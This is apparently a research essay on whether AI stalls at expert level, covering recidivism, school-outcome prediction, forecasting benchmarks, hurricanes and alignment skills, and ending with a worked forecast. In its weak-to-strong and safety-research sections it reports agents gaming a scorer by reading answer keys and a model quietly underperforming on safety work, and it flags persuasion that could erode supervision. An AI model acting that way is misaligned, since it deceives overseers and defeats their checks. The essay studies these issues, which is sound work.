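In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment and got 64% for people, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for a simple statistical model of their own. When such different predictors get such similar scores, the task itself may be the limit. But the people and the statistical model had only a few facts about each defendant, such as age, sex, current charge and past offences.

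Lin and colleagues then used two other sets of offenders and added ten facts about each person, including some about work and drug use. The share of correct yes-or-no predictions barely changed for people or for the model. This apparent limit came from the measure. Very few of these offenders had more than a 50% chance of reoffending, so the best prediction was nearly always "no", and telling a 5% risk from a 40% risk did not improve a model's score.

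Making that distinction does improve a ranking of offenders by risk. With the extra facts, the model ranked them better than before, while people hardly improved. In a group where 9% went back to prison or jail, the half that the model ranked as riskiest contained 80% of those who did, compared with 58% for the half that people ranked as riskiest and 50% expected for a random half. The original tie therefore seems to have occurred because both sides had so little information.

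When predictors see only a few facts, researchers can also estimate the best possible score directly by grouping people with identical descriptions and counting how many in each group reoffend. If 60% of a group do, nobody who sees only the description can expect to be right about that group more than 60% of the time. The groups have to be large, because a group of one always looks perfectly predictable. Errors in the labels also lower the measured limit. Arrest records, for example, miss crimes that the police never solved.

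The psychologist Paul Meehl made the wider comparison between formulas and expert judgement famous in 1954. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Lin and colleagues cite a later analysis of 41 studies that also found formulas reliably better than experts. Simple formulas therefore still had only a modest lead after half a century, which we would expect if they already captured most of the useful information in the data. But these reviews didn't compare formulas with more powerful models, so they can't show how much room for improvement was left.

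### How will a child do at school?

Matthew Salganik and colleagues tested more powerful models in the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results they published in 2020. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes, including evictions and lay-offs, for families in a long-running American study. One outcome was children's school grades at age 15. The teams had 12,942 survey answers and other measurements from each child's first nine years, along with the age-15 grades of 2,121 children.

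The best model for grades had an R² of 0.19, meaning its squared error was 19% lower than if it had predicted the average grade for every child. Its typical error was only 10% smaller, since √0.81 = 0.9.

The failure of so many different methods suggests that the limit is in the task, but all the teams learned from the same 2,121 children and may all have fallen short because they had too little data. Lundberg and colleagues point out that even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 features, a linear model with a term for each feature and each pair of features would have 500,500 numbers to estimate. Data on more children would reduce the error in those estimates. Researchers also can't estimate the task's limit by grouping identical cases, because the data include so many answers for each child that practically every child is unique.

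To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families. One girl's grades fell after her father died. His death came after the age-nine survey, the last one the models could use, so their data could not have included it. Another girl got better grades than predicted, perhaps because relatives and an elderly neighbour had helped her through a difficult childhood. A third had answered on the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option, but the two physically fought.

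Better questions might have captured the second and third cases, but the interviews did not reveal any small set of questions that would have greatly improved the predictions overall. People can also easily find a reason for an outcome once they know it, so the interviews are better evidence of what kinds of information were missing than of how much each kind would have helped.

A different kind of data might help more. In *Large language models predict cognition and education*, models used childhood essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict the writers' cognitive ability and education. The models did about as well as genetic data or expert assessments, or better. An essay may contain information that a survey with fixed answers leaves out.

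### Can AI predict world events better than people?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported in 2005 that specialists were barely better than chance at predicting political and economic events. He later described a small group of much better forecasters, whom he called *superforecasters*.

AI matched or nearly matched superforecasters in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, compares the two on a test called ForecastBench. The test converts Brier scores into an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), so always saying 50% scores 50 and being certain and right every time scores 100. Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) gives the October scores as 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people.

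In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, with models improving steadily by about 0.016 a year. A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, extrapolated that models would match superforecasters in November 2026. By July, the institute could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters, as it announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

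The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a stricter comparison. Ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI bots answer the same questions in the same season, and the bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combines each group's answers into a team forecast. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score against the professionals, where zero is a tie:

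| Season | Bots' score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The bots made no clear progress over the first four seasons, then almost closed the gap within a year. The change between spring and summer 2026 is too small to show whether they are still gaining. That summer, individual professionals still took the top four places in a ranking of all the people and bots.

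### Is the tie a task limit?

A ForecastBench score of 69 isn't enough to tell how close a forecaster is to the best possible score. If the more likely outcome of every question happened 89% of the time, even a perfect forecaster would score only 100 × (1 − √(0.89 × 0.11)), or about 69. If the questions were more predictable, a forecaster with the same score could still improve a lot.

Comparing individual forecasts is more useful. Two forecasters who make the best possible use of the same information must give the same probabilities. If their scores tie but their forecasts differ, at least one of them is short of the limit, and averaging their forecasts will improve on both. When two forecasts differ by d, the Brier score of their average is d²/4 lower than the average of their two scores. For example, if two forecasters both score 0.10 and always differ by 20 percentage points, the average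 of their forecasts would score 0.09.

People and bots seem to disagree in this way. In spring 2026 the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. The best single bot trailed the professionals by 4.5 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed by about two points. These differences are noisy, but they suggest even the best bot was missing something others had found.

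Some of the bots' weaknesses are easy to fix, such as their inability to read some web pages that people can read (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville expects their occasional overconfidence and missed connections to be harder to fix, though probably not impossible. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks AI's main advantage is the amount of research it can do. One system read election results in Amharic to answer a single question. If reading more improves the bots' forecasts, some of the uncertainty that looked irreducible to people came from their lack of time to do the research.

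ForecastBench also lets entrants see a recent market price or crowd forecast for about half of its questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that the benchmark's own baseline models scored 68.1 on these questions when they saw the price and 51.5, close to guessing, when they didn't. An entrant that simply copied the price would have scored 70.9.

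Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. But superforecasters had a better Brier score than the market (0.083 versus 0.100) on the 57 market questions with known outcomes that they had answered. This is modest evidence that forecasts better than the price were possible.

The scoring adds further uncertainty because the superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024 and the newest AI systems have answered different ones. The institute adjusts for difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, adds in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that some system will eventually pass the human score by luck if developers enter enough of them. The Metaculus results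 don't depend on an old human score, so they are better evidence that human and AI forecasters are nearly level.

### Hurricanes

A new method can reveal that experts had not reached the limit of a task, as it did in hurricane forecasting. In the 2025 Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths more accurately, on average, than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts did.

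A lead of this kind limits how much of the official error can be irreducible. If a model's average error is 30% smaller than the official one, at most about 70% of the official error is irreducible. The true share could be much lower, because the model may still be far from perfect. A few unusual storms can sway the results of a single season, but the average error of the official three-day track forecast has also fallen by more than half since 1990.

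The official forecasters already had AI models, so they could have come closer to DeepMind's results by relying more on its model. If a model and the official forecasters predicted a storm's strength equally well, both might be near the limit for any forecast, or both might lack the same information about the storm. If better measurements then improved both forecasts, missing information would be the more likely explanation.

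## Which skills needed for alignment are likely to stall?

Forecasters eventually learn whether an event happened. Researchers who work on AI *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, often get no such answer. Many of them hope AI will take over much of their work, which would require at least four skills:

- *Empirical safety research* means running experiments on AI systems, such as testing whether a training method makes a model more honest.
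- *Judging stronger systems* means finding the faults in work by an AI that is better at the task than the judge.
- *Conceptual research*, as Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, defines it, covers questions that experiments and formal methods can't easily settle, such as what it would mean for people to stay in control of a far more capable system.
- *Moral and philosophical reasoning* includes working out how ideas such as harm or consent apply to new situations.

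Persuasion belongs on the list as a danger, because a very persuasive system could talk people out of supervising it. The cases so far suggest four questions to ask about each skill:

1. Is there an outcome signal? Go programs learned from wins, so human opinion did not limit them.
2. Are human errors independent? If so, a model can filter them out, as the chess model trained on weak players did.
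3. Can a test register better-than-expert work? Translation contests often couldn't.
4. Is there room above the experts? In event forecasting, chance limits how much anyone can gain.

Ability may stall in a skill that has neither an outcome signal nor independent errors. If the test for a skill is too weak, scores will stall whether or not ability improves, and developers will struggle to tell which changes to a system help. The ratings below are based on judgment rather than measurement.

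| Skill | Outcome signal? | Independent errors? | Test above expert level? | Room above experts? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical safety research | Often | Partly | Often | Yes | No general stall |
| Judging stronger systems | Partly | Seldom | Partly | Yes | Stall on work nobody can check |
| Conceptual research | Rarely | Seldom | Rarely | Probably | Flat scores, perhaps flat ability |
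| Moral and philosophical reasoning | Almost never | Seldom | Almost never | Disputed | Flat scores, perhaps flat ability |
| Persuasion | Yes | Matters little | Yes | Probably | No stall at the human level |

### Experiments give quick feedback

In much empirical research, an AI system can quickly find out how well it did. For example, it can check whether code runs or whether a detector catches the faults that researchers planted. When METR compared AI agents with 61 machine-learning experts on seven research tasks in 2024, the agents beat experts who had two hours but lost to experts who had eight.

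Agents have since caught up on tasks of this kind. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measured each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

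The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so an estimate of 27 hours could become anything from 12 to 62 hours.

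Agents do less well on the tasks that researchers give them in the course of their work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. It is possible to check whether inference code works, so agents are not yet good at every task with a checkable outcome. Still, their progress on research tasks overall has not stalled, since their success rate doubled in seven months.

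*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do because they favour tasks that a program can mark. It compares estimates of the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. Those extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's internal data for comparable models, and 41 times as long as Google's figure.

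Impossible tasks, an objection that Naam discusses, could explain some of this gap. If 15% of the tasks that researchers hand over are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Because success falls gradually as tasks get longer, requiring 94% instead of 80% would make the measured horizon much shorter.

People working with AI are getting faster too. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a script that trains a model. The group with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. This was a pilot on one task with a clear score, the kind of task where we would expect the fastest progress based on the four questions.

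The same caution applies to the overall pace of AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The research group Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

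Safety research fits the pattern less well than research on making models more capable. If a team tests a model for deception and finds none, either the model is honest or the test missed something. A training method can also work on today's models but fail on stronger ones, and nobody can check that until the stronger ones exist. Bugs differ from one researcher to the next, but a whole field can share a wrong idea of what to measure, so errors are only partly independent. A low score may also reflect a model's effort rather than its ability. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without saying so.

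### Choosing a question is harder to test than answering it

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. Fortune (2026) reports that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

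*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he had, but mostly failed to pick better research questions.

The four questions suggest a reason for the difference. Experts can usually name what is wrong with a design, such as a comparison of two groups that differ in other ways. They have no checklist for whether a question is worth asking, and it may take ten years to find out. But models may simply be improving at design first. Hall and Myers also mention broader analyses in which AI is already better than human experts at directing its own research, and this ability doubles about every three months from December 2025.

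Safety researchers need good tests of AI systems, and METR asked models to design some. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. The article also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

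Those statements are hard to reconcile, unless a design can be nearly good enough and still not worth using. The improvement over the year is evidence against a stall so far. But the staff's opinion was the reference standard, so any improvement they couldn't recognise would not have counted.

### Can weak judges train stronger systems?

Human judges leave plenty of room for improvement. Professional linguists, for example, found fewer than half of the errors that other professionals had marked in the same translations. Testers can also plant errors in a piece of work and count how many a judge finds, which provides an outcome signal. But they can only plant errors they have thought of, and a stronger system may make other kinds.

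In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied how much a weak judge's mistakes hold back a stronger system. They used a small language model in place of the human judge:

1. They trained the small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples. Many of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained a much larger model on those faulty labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do.
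4. They calculated how much of the gap between the small model and that best case the larger model had closed.

Suppose the small model scores 60%, the larger model scores 75% after learning from the small model's labels, and a copy of the larger model trained on correct answers scores 80%. The larger model has then recovered (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 75% of the gap.

Burns and colleagues used 22 language tasks, chess puzzles, and a test of predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about 25% of the gap when its teacher was roughly as able as GPT-2. This rose to nearly 80% when the training also encouraged GPT-4 to keep its confident answers where they differed from the teacher's. GPT-4 had already learned a lot about these tasks in pretraining, so it could treat many of the teacher's mistakes as noise.

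Results were much worse for predicting people's preferences, where the strong model recovered only about 10% of the gap by default. That task most closely resembles how developers train chatbots on human ratings. Burns and colleagues also warned that human mistakes may be harder to ignore than a small model's, because a model pretrained on human writing has learned to predict human mistakes. This is the main reason to rate judges' errors as seldom independent.

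Anthropic gave the same research problem to AI agents in April 2026. Its human researchers had recovered 23% of the gap after seven days of work, and nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97% within five more days. The experimenters had the correct answers, so they could score every idea. Some agents tried to exploit the scoring, for instance by running code to read the correct answers instead of learning from the weak teacher. Their best method gave no clear improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models. The experiment is therefore better evidence about AI's skill at empirical research than about its ability to supervise work that nobody can score.

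*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested two tasks with no answer key. In one, a model read a proposal for an alignment project and planned the best first experiment. In the other, a smaller model wrote short stories. Each model learned from the scores of a judge about as capable as itself, and a much stronger model stood in for a human expert.

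Training the writers directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 18 points for plans and 39 for stories. Training on the weak judge's scores raised the expert's scores by about 7 points for plans and 3 for stories, or 39% and 8% of those gains. Within a few hundred training steps, the expert's scores began to fall while the weak judge's kept rising. The writers had learned what earned high marks from the weak judge, and some of it made the work worse. The 39% and 8% are best cases, because Ye and Benton used the expert to find the point just before the decline.

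The weak judges improved when they learned from the expert's written criticism of recent work. The judge for plans then recovered the whole gain with a tenth as much expert feedback, and the judge for stories recovered about 80% with up to 20 times less. A judge that learned only from the expert's numerical scores was much easier to exploit. These methods reduce the need for scarce expert judgment, but the expert's opinion is still the reference standard.

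Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, derives a minimum error for learning from limited judges. Suppose people want one of M equally likely things, and their feedback carries at most C bits of information about which one. If every wrong guess counts as a full error, the error rate is at least

1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M.

With 1,024 possibilities and 4 bits of information, the minimum error rate is 1 − (4 + 1)/10, or 50%. More labels can't lower this minimum if they add no information. The theorem assumes a fixed limit on the information, but adding a judge with different blind spots could raise that limit.

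Developers can also use other models as judges, or reward a model when its answers to repeated attempts agree. Yang and colleagues warn that such feedback is more prone to correlated errors. A model and its judge may adapt to each other until performance measured by independent standards stagnates or falls. If the judge's scores keep rising meanwhile, developers who watch only those scores won't notice the stall.

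### Fields without agreed tests

Carlsmith thinks alignment may need a lot of conceptual research, and he describes philosophy as a way of extending ideas to unfamiliar cases. Philosophers propose a definition, test it against examples, and revise either the definition or their judgment about an example, whichever seems less secure. For example, someone might define knowledge as justified true belief. If a woman looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time, her belief about the time is true and justified, but most people would say she doesn't know the time. The definition fails because it conflicts with an intuition, and no experiment could show that the intuition is right.

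Carlsmith argues that AI systems will have to make many such extensions because they will meet situations unlike any in their training. He suspects that ethics may be even harder to evaluate than other conceptual research. It may also depend on facts about people instead of having one objectively correct answer.

The computer scientist Wei Dai raised a more basic worry in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019). He suggested that philosophical debate may never end because every argument can meet a new counterargument, whereas a correct proof settles a mathematical question. If he is right, a judge who stops after any fixed number of rounds can still pick the wrong side. Dai also fears that AI will speed up technology more than it speeds up the philosophy people need to use that technology well.

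Conceptual researchers' errors are probably correlated, because alignment is a small field whose members read the same papers and often share assumptions about what advanced AI will be like. If the judgments of 100 researchers had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average would be about as informative as the average of 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.5), or roughly two, independent judgments. A model that learned to give the field's most common answer would therefore gain little from pooling so many researchers' judgments.

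Moral reasoning has the same weakness on a larger scale. A panel of educated Europeans in 1700 would mostly have marked down an argument that slavery is always wrong. Carlsmith's standard is the philosophy that people would endorse on reflection. Nobody has finished reflecting, so a system could surpass today's experts by that standard, but the standard is of little use for testing it. Testers can compare a system only with what people think now, so a system that is ahead of them will look mistaken.

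There is also a good case that reasoning learned on checkable tasks carries over to other work. Careful work in any field requires tracking assumptions, noticing contradictions and looking for counterexamples, and training on mathematics and code rewards all of these. People probably gained their ability to do philosophy in a similar way, since being good at philosophy would have done little to help them survive and reproduce. Carlsmith himself, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks sufficiently advanced AI will probably become capable of human-like philosophy by default, although perhaps later than people need it. He is more concerned about whether the systems will use that ability.

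Some parts of philosophy can also be checked. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype that breaks an answer into arguments with stated premises, records objections to them and checks formalised arguments in Lean. This check can show whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but not whether the premises are true or whether the formal version captures what a word like "harm" means. For example, the argument "every harmful act is illegal, and lying to a friend is harmful, so lying to a friend is illegal" would pass, even though its first premise is false.

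The evidence so far suggests that progress on checkable tasks carries over only partly to hard-to-score ones. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on both kinds of task. But Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a comparison that depends on whose scores counted as correct. One of METR's researchers expects trends on hard-to-score tasks to remain difficult to establish. A decade of flat scores in philosophy would therefore be weak evidence that ability had stopped improving.

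### Persuasion has an outcome signal

Persuasion is easier to measure than philosophy. A researcher can ask people how strongly they agree with a statement, let them talk to a model, and ask again. The change in their answers measures how persuasive the model was, so no expert has to say which argument was best. A company can get a similar signal from purchases or donations. Independent errors matter little here, because a system can learn from what works on people instead of copying skilled persuaders. The test can also show when a system is more persuasive than any human.

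Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest study of what makes models persuasive, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025). Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model added about 1.6 percentage points to its effect on people's opinions. Training for persuasion after pretraining raised the effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue by up to 27%.

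If a conversation normally shifts opinions by nine points, a 51% increase adds about 4.6 points, as much as nearly three tenfold increases in computation. These returns to training suggest that persuasion won't level off, even though returns to size alone are slow. Training is also much cheaper than making a model hundreds of times larger.

AI does not seem to stall at the typical person's level of persuasion. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had either a language model or a person with a cash incentive try to steer online quiz takers towards particular answers. The quiz takers went along with the model about 7.6 percentage points more often than with the human persuaders. Those persuaders were ordinary online participants, so the result doesn't show that AI has passed the best negotiators or campaigners.

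It is uncertain how far AI can surpass the best human persuaders, because people can only be moved so far, and many would never sit through a long political conversation outside a paid study. But there is no reason for that limit to match the level of the best human persuader. In the Hackenburg study, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Training on people's approval of answers they can't check creates the same danger in research, because a system can raise its rating either by improving its work or by arguing for it more convincingly.

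## How should past stalls change a forecast of superhuman AI?

A flat score near expert level should usually change a forecast very little, because many tests would produce a flat score whether or not AI had stalled. Before any scores arrive, past cases are more useful for estimating how likely a stall is and how long it might last.

### How much does a flat score prove?

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to have stalled at expert level on some skill or to have passed the experts. A new generation of models then scores the same as the last one. If AI has stalled, the chance of this result is 95%. If AI has passed the experts but the test tops out at their level, the chance is still 80%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the chance of a real stall as

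(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 54%.

The flat score has raised it by only four points. On a test that leaves room above the experts, a system that had passed them might get a flat score just 10% of the time. Replacing 0.80 with 0.10 raises the answer to 90%. The same method works for a rising score:

| Test | Chance of a stall after a flat score | Chance of a stall after a rising score |
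|---|---|---|
| Tops out at expert level | 54% | 20% |
| Leaves room above experts | 90% | 5% |

Even a test that tops out can therefore provide decent evidence against a stall, though hardly any for one. Flat scores on five such tests would raise the chance of a stall to 70% if the tests were independent, but tests of one skill often share judges or methods, so the increase is usually smaller.

Pass-or-fail marking can also hide progress. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested 12 models, released over three years, on reproducing an AI safety experiment, and checked each attempt against 14 requirements. Almost every attempt failed as a whole until GPT-5, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. If a model meets each requirement independently 80% of the time, it meets all 14 in only 4% of attempts. At 95%, it meets all 14 in 49% of attempts. This was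 a single task with three attempts per model, but the arithmetic applies to any project that fails if one part is wrong.

### Which past cases make a fair comparison?

Forecasters often start from a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar to the one they want to predict. Choosing the cases by subject works badly here. Neurogammon and TD-Gammon both played backgammon, but only TD-Gammon, which learned from the outcomes of games, came close to the best human players. Coding also covers different skills. METR's *Research Update* (2025) found that AI agents of early 2025 often wrote code that worked but wasn't ready to use, because of its quality, formatting or lack of tests. Whether code runs is easy to check, like who won a chess game, but how well it is written is more a matter of judgment, like the quality of a translation.

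A better reference class matches the skill on whether systems can learn from outcomes and whether tests can detect better-than-expert work. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research in a similar way. In "number-go-up" work, researchers try to improve a clear measurement. In normal science, they can test a hypothesis against data or check a proof. Conceptual research allows neither kind of check. Alignment research includes all three, so a single forecast for it would mix skills with very different prospects.

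It also matters whether the AI can check its own work as it goes. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from spring 2026, describes agents that write tests for a large program, run them, fix what fails and repeat. An agent with poor judgement can still finish, because the tests catch most of its mistakes. The post estimates that the time horizon on easily checked software tasks was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a ratio of about four.

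Easy checking may not be the only reason AI succeeds at large software projects. A comment on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that AI also succeeds because these projects are easy to split into pieces and delegate. If so, AI would do less well on a long task that is hard to divide, even if the result was easy to check.

Only a handful of past cases match on these points, and their outcomes differ. Being able to learn from real outcomes makes a stall less likely but doesn't rule one out. Mammography systems, for example, could learn from biopsy results, yet they stayed near radiologists' level for years.

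### A worked forecast

Some experts judge whether a set of test results shows that a new AI system is safe to release. They rarely learn for certain whether they were right, and their work is usually measured against other experts' opinions. Translation and reading chest X-rays are therefore better comparisons than chess for forecasting AI's progress at this skill.

A forecast of when AI will pass the best people at this skill has three parts: how long AI takes to match them, whether it then stalls, and how long a stall lasts. Every value here is a guess, though past cases give some support for two of them:

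| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time to match top experts, from December 2026 | 1 year (30%), 3 years (40%) or 6 years (30%) | Guess |
| Chance of a stall at that level | 50% | Guess, from a few fields where experts' opinions set the standard |
| Length of a stall | 2 or 8 years, equally likely | Guess, since past pauses ran from about a year for forecasting bots to perhaps 20 for retinal photographs |

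The chance that AI takes three years to match the experts and then stalls for two is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10%. In that case it passes them after five years. Adding up all the combinations gives:

| AI passes the best people within | If stalls never happened | Allowing for a stall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30% | 15% |
| 3 years | 70% | 43% |
| 5 years | 70% | 53% |
| 10 years | 100% | 83% |

Raising the chance of a stall from 20% to 80% lowers AI's chance of passing the best people within five years from 63% to 42%. If the chance of a stall stays at 50% but all three guesses for how long AI takes to reach expert level are doubled, AI's chance of passing the best people in that time falls to about 23%. With these numbers, a forecaster would gain more from better estimates of when AI will match the experts than of how often AI stalls.

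Forecasters have to combine whole ranges of dates, because medians alone can mislead. A Redwood Research post gives an example with two milestones. The first is when an AI company would be better off losing all its human researchers than going back to the AI of 2020. The second is when AI beats top human experts at remote work. The post's median dates for the two are about 3.5 years apart, but its median estimate of the wait between them is only about 1.75 years. The possibility of very long delays at each stage pushes back the later median date, even though the typical wait is short.

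Once AI appears to match the experts, forecasters will need to allow for weak tests. If expert judges then give successive models the same marks for two years, forecasters should raise their estimate of the chance of a stall to only slightly above 50%.

### Does AI need experience to go further?

Silver and Sutton's argument for learning from experience gives a reason to expect more stalls in skills where a system gets no signal from outcomes. In 2025 they wrote that developers had used up most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model, or soon would. A system that acts and sees the results can keep producing harder training material for itself as it improves, which a fixed collection of human work can't provide. DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs from people, then generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

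Silver and Sutton also said that progress from imitating human data was slowing. AI progress as a whole won't necessarily slow as a result. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that the acceleration it measured came from reasoning models, which developers train partly on checkable answers. This fits Silver and Sutton's view that another source of data has to take over.

Silver and Sutton expect the world to supply plenty of rewards, such as costs, exam results and heart rates. Some arrive slowly, and the two acknowledge that physical trials, such as those for new drugs, could slow AI's improvement. It is harder to think of a reward for judging whether an AI system is safe. An accident would show that a system judged safe was not, but years without one might mean only that the system had never met the situation in which it would fail.

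On a stricter version of the argument, superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, requires both exploration and ground truth. The system has to try things nobody has taught it and find out from the world whether they worked. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, applies this to AI systems that improve themselves inside a data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed expects isolated systems to get better at their own tests without getting much better at the skills those tests are meant to measure.

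Reed's strongest point is that for most jobs the necessary data doesn't exist yet. The internet is full of code, but for most other work it holds descriptions and advice rather than records of someone doing the job. Learning from these is like learning chess from commentary without seeing the games. More efficient learning doesn't help when nobody has made the records to learn from, and Reed doubts that simulations can replace them, because a simulator can't predict how millions of customers or voters will react.

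One reply is that judgement can improve without ground truth. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* points out that people who think for a long time about mathematics get better at telling which ideas are plausible and important, even if they never use a proof checker. Another reply is that existing data may contain patterns nobody has found, as Brahe's records did before Kepler. Both replies work best for subjects where a careful thinker can discover a contradiction. They are weaker for predicting how a new kind of AI will behave, because a consistent theory about that can still be false.

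### Would a shortage of data stop progress or slow it?

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that AI progress will slow above human level but won't stall for long. An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI does the research that improves AI, so each advance comes faster than the last.

Forethought gives two reasons for the slowdown. First, developers now improve their data by paying experts for demonstrations or by building exercises from software that people have written. No such material exists above the level of top experts, so AI would have to create it, for example by thinking for longer about each answer. Second, new techniques lack the millions of tutorials and examples from which models learned the old ones. Forethought calls this disadvantage the "paradigm tax".

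The claim that progress would still accelerate depends on the shortage slowing every step by about the same proportion. Suppose successive advances would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, so progress still accelerates. But if the slowdown compounds, multiplying those times by 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375, each advance takes 18 months and progress does not accelerate. Forethought argues that the slowdown should stay proportionally the same, and would be surprised if these shortages more than doubled the length of the explosion. Nobody has been able to measure the slowdown in AI research beyond the human level.

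Forethought is less confident about the period before an explosion. It says that a lack of data on skills such as research taste (the ability to recognise which ideas are worth pursuing) could significantly delay the automation of AI research. In the worked forecast, this delay would lengthen the time to expert level, while the better learning methods Forethought expects would shorten any stall.

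The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel puts more weight on how inefficiently models learn. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel (2026) estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Even 100 trillion tokens is 500,000 times the human total. Patel doesn't think evolution explains the difference, because the human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to store a trained model, and because an educated person can learn a new programming language without another hundred teachers.

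Larger models need less data, but Patel argues that size can't close the gap either. He uses the scaling law from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, which predicts a model's error as

E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants. With the paper's exponents (α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), the best use of a fixed amount of computation makes the parameter term about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large without raising the total error. It would therefore need 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5 times, less data. Patel rounds this to ten, which is tiny beside a factor of 500,000.

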